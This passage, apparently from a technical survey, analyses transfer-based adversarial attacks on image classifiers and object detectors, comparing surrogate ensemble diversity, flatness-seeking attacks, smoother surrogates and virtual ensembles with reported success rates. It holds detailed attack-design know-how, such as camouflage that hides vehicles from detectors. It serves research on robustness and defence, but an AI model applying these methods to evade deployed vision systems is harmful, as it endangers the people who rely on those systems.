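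Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability, so removing quirks won't remove all of it. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images didn't transfer and that a new model learned nothing from them, which fits the trend among the five architectures.

Nakkiran's method also uses a surrogate ensemble, but in reverse, to build images that fool one network without fooling ten helper networks. The helpers differed only in their random starting points, and the new network was trained the same way, so the premises about sampling and membership both held. The images also failed to fool the new network, which is unusually clean support for the sampling argument. The experiment also shows that images that fool one network and almost no others exist within the usual budget of 8/255.

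Another commentator, Eric Wallace, suggested that the classifier trained on mislabelled images just copies the model that produced the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copies that model's features, but replied that it could classify ordinary photographs only if those features were useful.

Li and colleagues object that the features are useful only for supervised training. They trained networks on images that contained only the fragile features and divided the accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the ratio was 0.645 for supervised training but 0.141 for a diffusion model and 0.074 for contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. With robust features, all three ratios were between 0.77 and 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts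 tied to one way of learning, which would explain why their adversarial examples rarely fooled networks trained by a different method. This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' account more than it refutes it. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed that the data isn't the only cause and that some architectures might not learn the features at all.

The line between fragile and meaningful features may not be sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look like noise on their own but accompany the meaningful ones. Consistent with this, the perturbations of Liu and colleagues (2024) looked more like the target object as the number of surrogates grew. With all 64 surrogates and a very large budget of 64/255, they showed cat fur, tyres, antlers and feathers. The patterns that remain after averaging over many models may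 be those that nearly any image classifier needs. If so, a large ensemble could fool victims that don't share its fragile features, including some trained by other methods. Nobody has measured which kind of feature is responsible for the fooling as an ensemble grows.

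## What makes a set of surrogates diverse, and when that helps

If surrogates are a sample from the population the victim belongs to, several near-copies of one model are a poor sample, so researchers often advise attackers to use diverse surrogates. But they use "diverse" for at least four properties, and a set of models can have one without the others. In the available tests, including one model of the victim's broad type helped much more than mixing several kinds of convolutional network, which helped only a little.

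### Four meanings of diversity

A set of surrogates is most often called diverse when the models have different architectures. An attacker can check this from the models' names, but there is no agreed measure of how different a ResNet is from a VGG or a vision transformer.

Surrogates can also differ in the data or procedures their developers used to train them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* showed that such differences can block transfer even between two ResNet-50s. Training also affects how good a surrogate is. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, three transformers with the same architecture but different training. An attack tailored to transformers cut other models' average accuracy to 36% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 25% with BEiT-B and 19% with DeiT-B. With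 a more general attack, the three were within four points of one another, and DeiT-B was the worst surrogate.

The third meaning concerns gradients. For $K$ surrogates with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_K$ at an image, the usual measure is the average cosine over all pairs,

$$\bar c = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|},$$

which researchers then average over many images. A lower value means a more diverse set.

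The fourth is disagreement between predictions. For models $f_i$ and $f_j$ and a set of images $D$, it is the share of images to which they give different labels:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)\neq f_j(x)].$$

The variance term in Yao and colleagues' split of the loss is a related measure that uses scores instead of labels.

These measures can contradict one another. Yang and colleagues tested only on images that all their models classify correctly, so the models' predictions on those images show no diversity. But their surrogates' gradients were almost orthogonal, so the same models look extremely diverse by that measure.

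Models with different architectures can also have more similar gradients than models with the same kind of architecture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. Swin-T, a transformer, had gradients closer to those of the convolutional detectors in their pool than YOLOv3 did, although YOLOv3 is itself convolutional.

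Models with the same architecture can also share few adversarial examples. In their study of robust defences, Wang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one with a budget of 4/255. Examples built on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and examples built on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The 0.4% rate is low partly because the robust network is hard to fool. Even with full access to it, the same attack succeeded only 32.2% of the time.

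### Drawing new surrogates at every step

Yang and colleagues' Selective Ensemble Attack draws a few surrogates at random from a pool for each step. It is otherwise an ordinary momentum attack with logit fusion, usually run for ten steps, so its extra diversity comes from changing the surrogates during the attack.

If an attack draws $m$ models at random from a pool of $s$ at each of $T$ steps, it uses $s\big(1-(1-m/s)^T\big)$ different models on average. With four models drawn from twenty at each of ten steps, this is about 18. Each step takes about as much computation as attacking four fixed models, but over the whole run the attack optimises the image against nearly the whole pool.

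Yang and colleagues tested the attack with momentum, a pool of twenty convolutional networks and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the average success rate (%) on each type of victim.

| Victims | Same four at every step | Four redrawn at every step | All twenty at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional networks | 90.5 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 2 vision transformers | 53.4 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
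| 4 defended models | 73.4 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| All eight | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |

Redrawing the models achieved about three quarters of the gain from using all twenty. The gain was 15.8 points when the base attack used momentum alone, but only 3.0 to 4.1 points with three stronger base attacks that already succeeded at least 86% of the time with four fixed surrogates. The attacker also has to keep all twenty models in memory or spend extra time loading them. When Yang and colleagues counted the loading time, drawing two models at each step took about as long as using four fixed ones and succeeded more often, 82.4% against 72.7%.

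They explain the result by separating diversity within a step from diversity across steps. In a smaller experiment, attacks using three fixed surrogates succeeded 30.8% of the time on average against four defended models. Adding a fourth model to the pool while still using only three at each step raised this to 35.1%. Using all four at every step gave 35.2%, so nearly all the benefit came from adding the fourth model to the pool.

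Their gradient measurements add little to this explanation. The cosine between the ensemble's gradients at consecutive steps, which they use to measure diversity across steps, fell only from 0.0023 to 0.0022 when the pool grew from three models to four. The attack also changes the image between steps, so the cosine doesn't isolate the effect of changing the models.

If an attack draws two surrogates per step from a pool of twenty, ten steps without repeats use every model exactly once, while ten steps with repeats use about 13 different models. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without repeats and 83.5% with them. A method that learned which models to pick reached 83.0%, so there was no sign that careful selection beats using every model once.

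### One family or several

The pool in the main experiment was larger and more varied than the fixed set, so that experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. Yang and colleagues also compared five sets of four surrogates, using all four at every step. Four of the sets each came from a single family of convolutional networks, and the fifth had one model from each family. DPNs, or dual path networks, combine ideas from ResNets and DenseNets.

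| Surrogates | Average over all eight victims | Average without the two convolutional victims |
|---|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| Four DPNs | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| Four ResNets | 73.3 | 65.6 |
| Four DenseNets | 76.5 | 69.9 |
| One from each family | 78.5 | 71.9 |

The last column leaves out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, because each seems to have been both a victim and a member of one of the surrogate sets. Examples built on the VGGs fooled VGG-19 99.9% of the time, and examples built on the DenseNets fooled DenseNet-121 at the same rate. On the other six victims, the mixed set led the DenseNets by 2.0 points, and by about 2 points with a different base attack.

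The mixed set did considerably better than a typical single family, which averaged 72.1% over all eight victims. But some of that lead may come from the particular models in the set. Yang and colleagues tried only one mixture, and it included the deepest of the four DPNs and a large DenseNet. Comparing many random mixtures with many random single-family sets would show how much of the lead comes from mixing.

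The number of surrogates seems to matter more than their variety here. On the six victims in the last column, the attack that repeatedly drew four models from a pool of twenty averaged 85.3%, about 13 points above the mixed set of four.

### Selecting surrogates by their gradients

The 2026 study of object detectors chose surrogates by the third meaning of diversity. Liu and colleagues wanted a paint pattern that would hide a vehicle from many detectors. They computed the gradient cosine for every pair of detectors in a pool and started with the least similar pair. They then repeatedly added the detector $j$ that minimised

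$$\max_{i \in S} \cos(g_i, g_j),$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far. The rule judges each candidate by its closest match in the set, so it avoids near-duplicates. It selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

In a driving simulator, the resulting camouflage pushed a detector's confidence in the vehicle below 50% in 76.8% of cases on the surrogates, 82.1% on unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% on unseen transformers. On a 1:18 scale model photographed in the real world, the rates were 65.7%, 72.8% and 70.6%. The surrogates were harder to fool than the unseen detectors, perhaps because the rule favours unusual models.

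These rates come from a complete system that also disrupts the detectors' internal features and realigns conflicting gradients, so they don't measure the value of the selection rule. The evidence for the rule comes from comparisons between smaller sets. Two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, worked far worse as a pair of surrogates than mixed pairs did. Adding a fifth detector to the chosen four helped little, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its gradients being similar to those already covered, but diminishing returns from larger ensembles would produce the same result. They did not report a comparison with randomly chosen sets of four, which would test the rule directly.

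Some algebra suggests when such a rule should help. Scale every gradient to length 1, and let $\bar c_v$ be the average cosine between the surrogates' gradients and the victim's gradient $v$. The cosine between the surrogates' average gradient $\bar g$ and the victim's is then

$$\cos(\bar g, v) = \frac{\bar c_v}{\sqrt{\big(1+(K-1)\,\bar c\big)/K}}.$$

In the formula, the match with the victim increases with the surrogates' similarity to the victim, $\bar c_v$, and decreases with their similarity to each other, $\bar c$. For four near-copies with $\bar c = 0.5$, reducing $\bar c$ to zero would improve the match by 58%. But ImageNet classifiers usually have almost orthogonal gradients. Reducing $\bar c$ to zero from 0.04, the highest average that the 2016 study found for any pair, would improve the match by only 6%, while doubling $\bar c_v$ would double the match. The formula covers only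 a single small step, but it suggests that a low-cosine rule is mainly useful for rejecting near-duplicates, and that resemblance to the victim matters more once those are removed.

Liu and colleagues' results with single surrogates fit this. A pattern built on Swin-T fooled convolutional detectors more often than one built on YOLOv3, and they attribute the difference to Swin-T's closer gradients.

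### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers is a larger test of whether resemblance between models matters. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and combines nearby pixels first. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer.

Li and colleagues attacked both types with a budget of 8/255, using 5,000 images that every victim classified correctly. Averaging their results by type gives these success rates, in percent:

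| Surrogate | Other convolutional victims | Other transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 54.9 |
| ViT-B | 66.9 | 77.5 |

Each surrogate worked best against models of its own type, as the resemblance claim predicts. Against the other type, ResNet-50 did 28 points worse, while ViT-B did only about 11 points worse. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports the same asymmetry, with much weaker transfer from Inception v3 to ViT-B than in the other direction. Resemblance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer is easier in one of them.

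The averages also hide differences within each type, and some victims are easier to fool than others whatever the surrogate. Examples built on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 97% of the time but ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design principles from transformers, only 71% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack tailored to transformers and run on ViT fooled four convolutional networks 68.9% of the time on average and three other transformers 68.5%.

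One reason for the divide between convolutional networks and transformers may be that they rely on different parts of a picture. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* describes a test in which noise replaced the regions that mattered most to a ResNet-18. Convolutional networks lost up to 30% of their accuracy on these images, while transformers lost less than 10%. But transformers might simply cope better with missing regions. Masking the regions that matter most to a transformer would help separate the two explanations.

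Surrogates that resemble the victim help, but an attacker can overcome much of the mismatch by using more surrogates of a different type. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, momentum attacks built on ResNet-50 alone fooled four transformers 22.8% of the time on average. Adding three more convolutional surrogates raised this to 54.4%, although the plain ViT was fooled only 32.2% of the time, much less often than the others. Attacks built on all twenty models in Yang and colleagues' pool, which also contained no transformers, fooled their two transformer victims 86.5% of the time.

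### Diversity as insurance

An attacker can choose surrogates that resemble the victim if its type is known, or use a mix of types if it isn't. Yang and colleagues started with three convolutional surrogates (ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11) and compared four candidates for a fourth model in the pool. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the Selective Ensemble Attack.

| Fourth surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
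|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B | 97.1 | 95.9 | 84.4 | 77.9 |
| CaiT-S | 96.8 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 84.0 |

The first two victims are convolutional and the last two are transformers. Choosing ViT-B instead of ResNet-50 lowered average success on the convolutional victims by 0.85 points and raised it on the transformers by 14.35. If these averages are typical, ViT-B is the better choice whenever the attacker thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that the victim is a transformer. The 0.85-point drop may understate the disadvantage of ViT-B against convolutional victims, because success on them was already close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to show. CaiT-S's 93.8% success on DeiT-B is probably also partly due to a close resemblance between the two models, since the same team developed both.

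Even with a mixed set of surrogates, success can vary among victims of the same broad type. With two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates and a budget of 8/255, plain averaging in the non-attention study had average success rates of 46.3% on convolutional victims and 39.3% on transformers. Among the transformers, success ranged from 51.7% on DeiT-B, a larger version of one of the surrogates, to 20.6% on Swin-B.

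It is also unclear which other traits to look for in a surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether more robust models make better surrogates, using ten models drawn from 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results give an attacker no reason to choose surrogates by robustness alone.

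Developers who test their own models also have to choose surrogates, but they can measure how similar each one is to the victim. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two surrogates, with at least one very similar to the victim and at least one very different from it. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs internally. The similar surrogate represents the case where an attacker has guessed the model's design, and the different one may reveal weaknesses that the similar one misses.

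## Flat loss regions and how they compare with diversity

Choosing varied surrogates is one way to keep a perturbation from relying on the quirks of a single model. Another is to look for an image whose loss stays high when either the image or a model's weights change slightly. Researchers call both properties flatness.

### Two kinds of flatness

Input flatness concerns the surroundings of the adversarial image. The model stays fixed, the pixels vary, and the image is in a flat region if

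$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le r}\big[J(x^{*},y)-J(x^{*}+\Delta,y)\big]$$

is small, meaning that no nearby image has a much lower loss. Weight flatness holds the images fixed and varies the weights. Developers sometimes train for it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss among nearby weights, in the hope that the network will do better on new images. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, point out that this hope is disputed, because some sharp networks also do well on new images and the correlation is weak in large ones.

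The two kinds are connected. If a network's first layer computes $Wx+b$, adding $s$ to the image $x$ has the same effect as adding $Ws$ to $b$, so a small shift of the image is equivalent to one particular small change to the model.

A one-dimensional example shows why input flatness could help transfer. Suppose an image is a single number $x$ and the surrogate's loss has two peaks, $5-100(x-1)^2$ near 1 and $4-2(x-3)^2$ near 3. An attack that only maximizes the surrogate's loss chooses $x=1$. Suppose the victim's loss curve has the same shape but lies 0.2 further to the right. The victim's loss at $x=1$ is then only 1, so it still gives the true label a probability of 0.37. At $x=3$ its loss is 3.92 and the probability is 0.02. In general, a shift of $s$ lowers the loss at the chosen point by $\tfrac12 h s^2$, where $h$ is the peak's curvature (the size of the second derivative), here 200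 for the sharp peak and 4 for the flat one. This assumes that the victim has both peaks, and the flatness of the surrogate's peak near 3 doesn't help if the victim has no peak there.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) describes two earlier attacks that look for flat peaks. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) moves the image to a nearby point where the attack works badly, then improves the attack from there. PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), subtracts a penalty for large gradients from the loss. Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so PGN estimates them from the difference between gradients at two neighbouring points.

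### The common weakness attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, built an ensemble attack around both quantities in the example, curvature and shift. (They are not the team behind AdaEA.) They use the negative of cross-entropy as the loss $L$, so the attack lowers $L$ and the peaks become valleys. For each model $i$, let $p_i$ be the bottom of the valley nearest to the image $x$, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient at the bottom is zero, so the average loss over models is approximately

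$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L_i(p_i)+\tfrac12 (x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big].$$

In one dimension, the second term is the $\tfrac12 h s^2$ from above. Chen and colleagues set the first term aside, arguing that a neural network's local optima are almost as good as its global optimum. But the results they cite are about optimizing weights during training, and they are not guaranteed to hold for optimizing the pixels of an image.

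For the second term, they assume that curvature and distance are uncorrelated and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big],$$

where $\|H_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A "common weakness" is an image for which both factors are small, so that the loss is flat and every model has an optimum close by. The attack has one procedure for each factor:

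- **Flatness.** The attack takes a step of about one brightness level in the direction that makes it less effective, computes the ensemble's gradient there, and uses that gradient to move forward. This adapts SAM from weights to pixels.
- **Closeness.** The surrogates take turns. The attack moves a working copy of the image along the first surrogate's gradient, computes the second surrogate's gradient at the new position, and so on, scaling each gradient to length 1. The copy's total movement determines the real step.

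The full attack, CWA, takes the flatness procedure's backward step and then updates the adversarial example using one surrogate at a time. It computes twice as many gradients as plain averaging.

The turn-taking comes from a second bound. If $g_i$ is surrogate $i$'s gradient and $M$ is a constant that depends on the curvatures, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x-p_i\|_2^2\le-\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j .$$

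Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack should make the gradients agree, and they show that attacking the surrogates in turn does so if the steps are very small. The argument has several gaps. The bound holds only where the gradients add up to zero, and there its right-hand side is $M$ times their average squared length. Smaller gradients would reduce it, but the attack raises the cosines between gradients, which don't depend on length. The steps aren't small either, because each has length 50. Across 150,528 values between 0 and 1, that is a typical change of 0.13 per value before clipping, twice the perturbation budget.

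The measured agreement among the six surrogates hardly changed, with an average cosine of 0.185 for plain momentum and 0.193 for CWA. These averages probably include each surrogate's cosine of 1 with itself, which would contribute 0.167. If so, the average cosine between different surrogates rose from about 0.02 to 0.03.

### Why its results vary so much

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called XCiT-S12. They repeated it with only the four ordinary ResNets. The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, at a budget of 16/255. The first two rows are without momentum and the last two with it, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

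| Surrogates | Victims | Plain averaging | Flatness step only | Turn-taking only | Both (CWA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary, 2 robust | 3 transformers | 44.3 | 65.5 | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| 4 ordinary, 2 robust | 8 adversarially trained | 29.8 | 36.5 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| 4 ordinary | 3 transformers | 58.3 | 67.7 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| 4 ordinary | 8 adversarially trained | 34.8 | 36.6 | 36.8 | 36.7 |

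Turn-taking helps greatly when the surrogates include robust models, but it has almost no effect, or hurts, when they don't. This is probably because it gives every surrogate equal influence. A robust network's loss changes slowly with the pixels, so under logit fusion the ordinary networks' larger gradients dominate. Scaling each gradient to the same length restores the robust network's influence, which helps most against victims that resemble that network. Chen and colleagues say that in other methods, the rest of the ensemble outweighs the one surrogate that resembles the victim.

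Their object-detection experiment also fits this explanation. They used YOLOv3 and the more easily fooled YOLOv5 as surrogates to make a patch meant to hide people from detectors when pasted into a photograph. Averaging the two models' losses produced a patch much like the one built on YOLOv5 alone. Across eight detectors, mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) was 31.5% with the averaged-loss patch, 36.1% with the YOLOv5 patch and 9.9% with the CWA patch.

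The table also helps explain CWA's 59.7% in the 2026 benchmark, about seven points below plain averaging. Wang and colleagues used four ordinary convolutional surrogates, so there was no minority of robust models for turn-taking to help. Their unseen victims were all transformers or defended models, whereas CWA's clearest gains with ordinary surrogates are on unseen convolutional networks. For example, it raised success on GoogLeNet from 87.7% to 98.4% with the four ResNets.

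The choice of models doesn't fully explain CWA's results. CWA trailed averaging by 14.7 points on the benchmark's transformers, compared with 5.2 in the third row above. It also lost 20 points on the denoiser HGD, where Chen and colleagues had found a gain of eight with the four ResNets. And it fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, against 99.4% for averaging. Failing on its own surrogate means CWA has a problem with optimisation as well as transfer, and the oversized inner steps may be the cause.

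None of this is evidence against the flatness step, which the benchmark didn't test separately. The step raised attack success on transformers by 9.4 points with the four ResNets, and by 8.3 points in another test with three Inception models and a ResNet-152.

### The objection that flatness is not enough

PGN and MEF are two leading flatness attacks. The PGN paper and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, both acknowledge that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer. Fan and colleagues tried to develop one and concluded that flatness alone doesn't guarantee transfer.

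They study the gap $D$ between the victim's loss and the surrogate's loss on the same image. For a small perturbation $\delta$, they bound the average of $D(x+\delta)^2$ by the sum of three parts:

1. how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on the clean image;
2. the squared size of the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial image;
3. the sum of the absolute second derivatives there, which measures curvature.

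The squared length of the perturbation multiplies the second and third parts, as well as the gradient difference in the first.

Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to mean only the second part, a small gradient. They illustrate the problem using $f(x)=\sin(x^2)$. The gradient is zero at every peak, so by that measure all the peaks are equally flat. But the curvature at a peak is $4x^2$, which is 6.3 at the first positive peak and 31.4 at the second. Shrinking only the gradient therefore doesn't steer an attack toward the first.

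This is a good argument against penalising the gradient at a single point, but Chen and colleagues define flatness by curvature, which would include the third part of the bound. The objection still holds for the first part, which no search for flat regions can remove. Fan and colleagues expect this part to be small when the two models make similar predictions. But Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that ImageNet classifiers can agree on a photograph and still have nearly orthogonal gradients. The bound is also loose at normal budgets, since the squared length of $\delta$ can reach 593 with a budget of 16/255. And because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't imply that images in sharp regions must fail.

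The paper's own attack, TPA, penalises the average gradient size over a region around the image, which also discourages curvature. Despite the paper's argument, TPA is therefore itself a flatness attack, with a better definition of flatness. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it fooled ViT 93.5% of the time and Swin 91.0%, compared with 62.6% and 60.8% for RAP.

### Smoother surrogates

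An attacker can also start with a surrogate whose loss is smooth around most images, and then run an ordinary attack on it.

Stopping training early is the method that takes the least computation. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved a copy of each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and attacked each copy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 copies that transferred best came from roughly epochs 20 to 40, whereas the networks reached their lowest validation loss after epoch 80. Momentum attacks on the best early copy reduced a separately trained DenseNet-121 to 2.2% accuracy, compared with 15.9% for attacks on the fully trained copy. The figures for GoogLeNet were 5.6% and 26.6%.

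The gains on ImageNet were less consistent. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 surrogate cut a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%, but undertraining MobileNet-v2 made it a slightly worse surrogate for three of five victims. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the gains to the lower curvature of the undertrained networks' loss, and *Going Further* (2023) also connects early stopping with flatness. An undertrained network may also have learned fewer quirks of its own, which would help transfer even if its loss were no flatter.

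Slight adversarial training is the other common method. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) recommends it for targeted attacks and attributes the benefit to robust features, not flatness. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested it on a larger scale with untargeted attacks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with perturbations of only up to 2/255, then attacked ordinary and robust versions of four small models with perturbations of up to 16/255. The ordinary versions kept 26.6% accuracy on examples from the robust surrogates and 32.9% on examples from the ordinary surrogates. The robust versions kept 13.2% and 48.1%, respectively.

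The advantage over ordinary surrogates is therefore about six points on ordinary victims and 35 on robust ones. Awad and colleagues present this as a paradox of adversarial training in general, but their models are only lightly robust. Most fall below 13% accuracy under a direct attack at 5/255. They also don't measure flatness. They attribute the result to shared features, citing maps in which a robust DenseNet relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relies on feather texture and background.

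Heavier adversarial training may help less than lighter training. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) credits *TRS* with linking transfer to the models' smoothness and the similarity of their gradients. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but may make its gradients less like those of ordinary models. If so, more training would help only until the loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness.

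### One smooth surrogate or several sharp ones

The one-dimensional example can be extended to compare the two approaches. Chen and colleagues assume in one of their proofs that the models' optima scatter randomly around a common centre. Let the variance of that scatter be $\sigma^2$, and let every peak have curvature $h$. An attacker who averages $n$ surrogates ends up at the mean of their optima, and the expected loss on a new victim falls short of the peak by

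$$\tfrac12 h\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1n\Big).$$

Adding surrogates can at most halve this shortfall, because the victim's optimum still lies some distance from the centre. Lowering the curvature reduces the shortfall in proportion. Suppose $\sigma^2=0.02$, which makes the typical shift between two models 0.2. The sharp peak of height 5 then gives an expected victim loss of 1 with one surrogate, 2.5 with four, and 3 with an unlimited number. The flat peak of height 4 gives 3.92 with only one surrogate.

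If all models share the same loss peaks, the flatness explanation predicts that one smooth surrogate will beat any number of sharp ones. Diversity matters when the models' peaks differ. An attacker with a single surrogate, however smooth, can't tell whether a peak is unique to that model. A peak that four very different models share is more likely to exist in a fifth, so on this view a varied ensemble should beat the single smooth surrogate.

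Wang and colleagues' benchmark tested single surrogates and ensembles with the same images, victim models and budget, so the two can be roughly compared. The table gives average success rates in percent. GNP penalises the gradient at the image itself, GRA averages gradients from neighbouring images without an explicit flatness penalty, and AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack to make the model smoother.

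| Surrogates | Attack | 4 transformers | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Momentum only | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | GNP | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-50 | RAP | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-50 | GRA | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-50 | PGN | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | AWT | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MEF | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| 4 convolutional | Momentum, averaged | 54.4 | 50.4 |

The best flatness attacks on one surrogate clearly beat plain averaging over four, which supports the flatness prediction. But the attacks that sample many neighbouring images compute more gradients per step than the four-surrogate attack, and the four surrogates were all convolutional, so this was a weak test of diversity. With twenty convolutional surrogates, Yang and colleagues reached 86.5% on two other transformers, so a large ensemble can apparently match MEF.

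It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from penalising sharpness. GNP, which penalises sharpness at a single image, adds only seven points on transformers. GRA has no such penalty and comes within five points of PGN, so most of PGN's gain may come from sampling neighbouring images. Averaging over neighbours indirectly favours flat peaks, since a narrow peak has a low average, but it also cancels erratic parts of the gradient, much as averaging over several models does.

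Flatness and diversity can also work together. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound on the attacker's loss on the victim, with separate terms for the sharpness of the surrogates' average loss and the mismatch between surrogates and victims. A flat region reduces only the first term, and a more representative set of surrogates reduces the second. The clearest experimental evidence that the benefits add up comes from Chen and colleagues' flatness step, which improved attacks that already used four surrogates. Those surrogates were all ResNets in one test and mostly Inception models in the other, so neither test shows how much flatness adds to a varied set. Comparing MEF on one surrogate with MEF on four very different ones, using the same total number of gradients, would show whether variety still helps once the attack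 has found a flat region.

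## Making one model stand in for many

Flatness attacks improve transfer from one surrogate by changing how they search for an adversarial image. Other methods change the surrogate itself. They derive many variants from one trained model and attack this "virtual ensemble" as if its members were separate models. This suits an attacker with few models to choose from. ImageNet classifiers are free to download, but a specialised task may have only one or two public models, and training several from scratch can make an attack impractical, as Li, He and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*. Running many models also takes time and memory. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) report in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* that entrants in the 2017 contest generally combined ten at most.

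An attacker can make one network imitate an ensemble by varying its internal computation, its weights or the image it receives. In the 2026 benchmark, the best methods that vary the weights or the image outperform attacks built on a real ensemble of four convolutional networks, even when the target is a transformer.

### Varying the computation

Ghost Networks make small random changes inside a trained network. In a ResNet, each block $l$ computes a correction $F_l(x_l)$ and adds it to its own input $x_l$, which bypasses the block through a skip connection. A ghost network rescales that bypass:

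$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \in [1-\Lambda,\,1+\Lambda].$$

The trained network has $\lambda_l = 1$ everywhere. Networks without skip connections get dropout instead, which sets each internal value to zero with probability $\Lambda$ and divides the rest by $1-\Lambda$ to keep the expected total the same. Li and colleagues chose $\Lambda$ so that accuracy fell by about 10%, which gave 0.22 for ResNet-50 and only 0.006 for Inception v3. The attack then repeats three operations:

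1. Draw new random factors for the whole network.
2. Compute the loss gradient of the resulting ghost at the current image.
3. Take an ordinary I-FGSM or momentum step and discard the factors.

Ten steps therefore use ten ghosts, at about the cost of attacking the original network.

The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and nine models, three of them adversarially trained. With momentum and ResNet-50 as the base, attacking the original network fooled the other models 29.4% of the time on average. Attacking one fixed ghost lowered the rate to 17.4%, because a ghost is a damaged copy of the network. Using a new ghost at every step raised it to 39.4%. Using ten new ghosts at every step raised it to 50.6%, but required ten times as much computation.

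Li and colleagues also compared ghosts with real models, using three gradients per step in each case. Average success over all nine models was 46.8% with three separately trained ResNet-50s, 52.5% with thirty ghosts of one ResNet-50, and 54.3% with thirty ghosts of all three. Independent training therefore added little once there were enough ghosts. But the three real networks shared an architecture, so the test doesn't show that ghosts can replace different architectures. When the attack used five different networks and was tested on the sixth, adding ghosts raised average success from 73.1% to 82.2%.

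Cao, Lu and colleagues apply the idea to vision transformers in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*. They start with four real models and make three variants of each. One variant switches off random attention heads (the parallel units that relate parts of the image to each other), another multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes a layer's features with a shuffled copy. They set the strength of each change by building adversarial examples on the variant and measuring how often these fool the other three surrogates. The attack also gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss and takes steps three times as large as usual.

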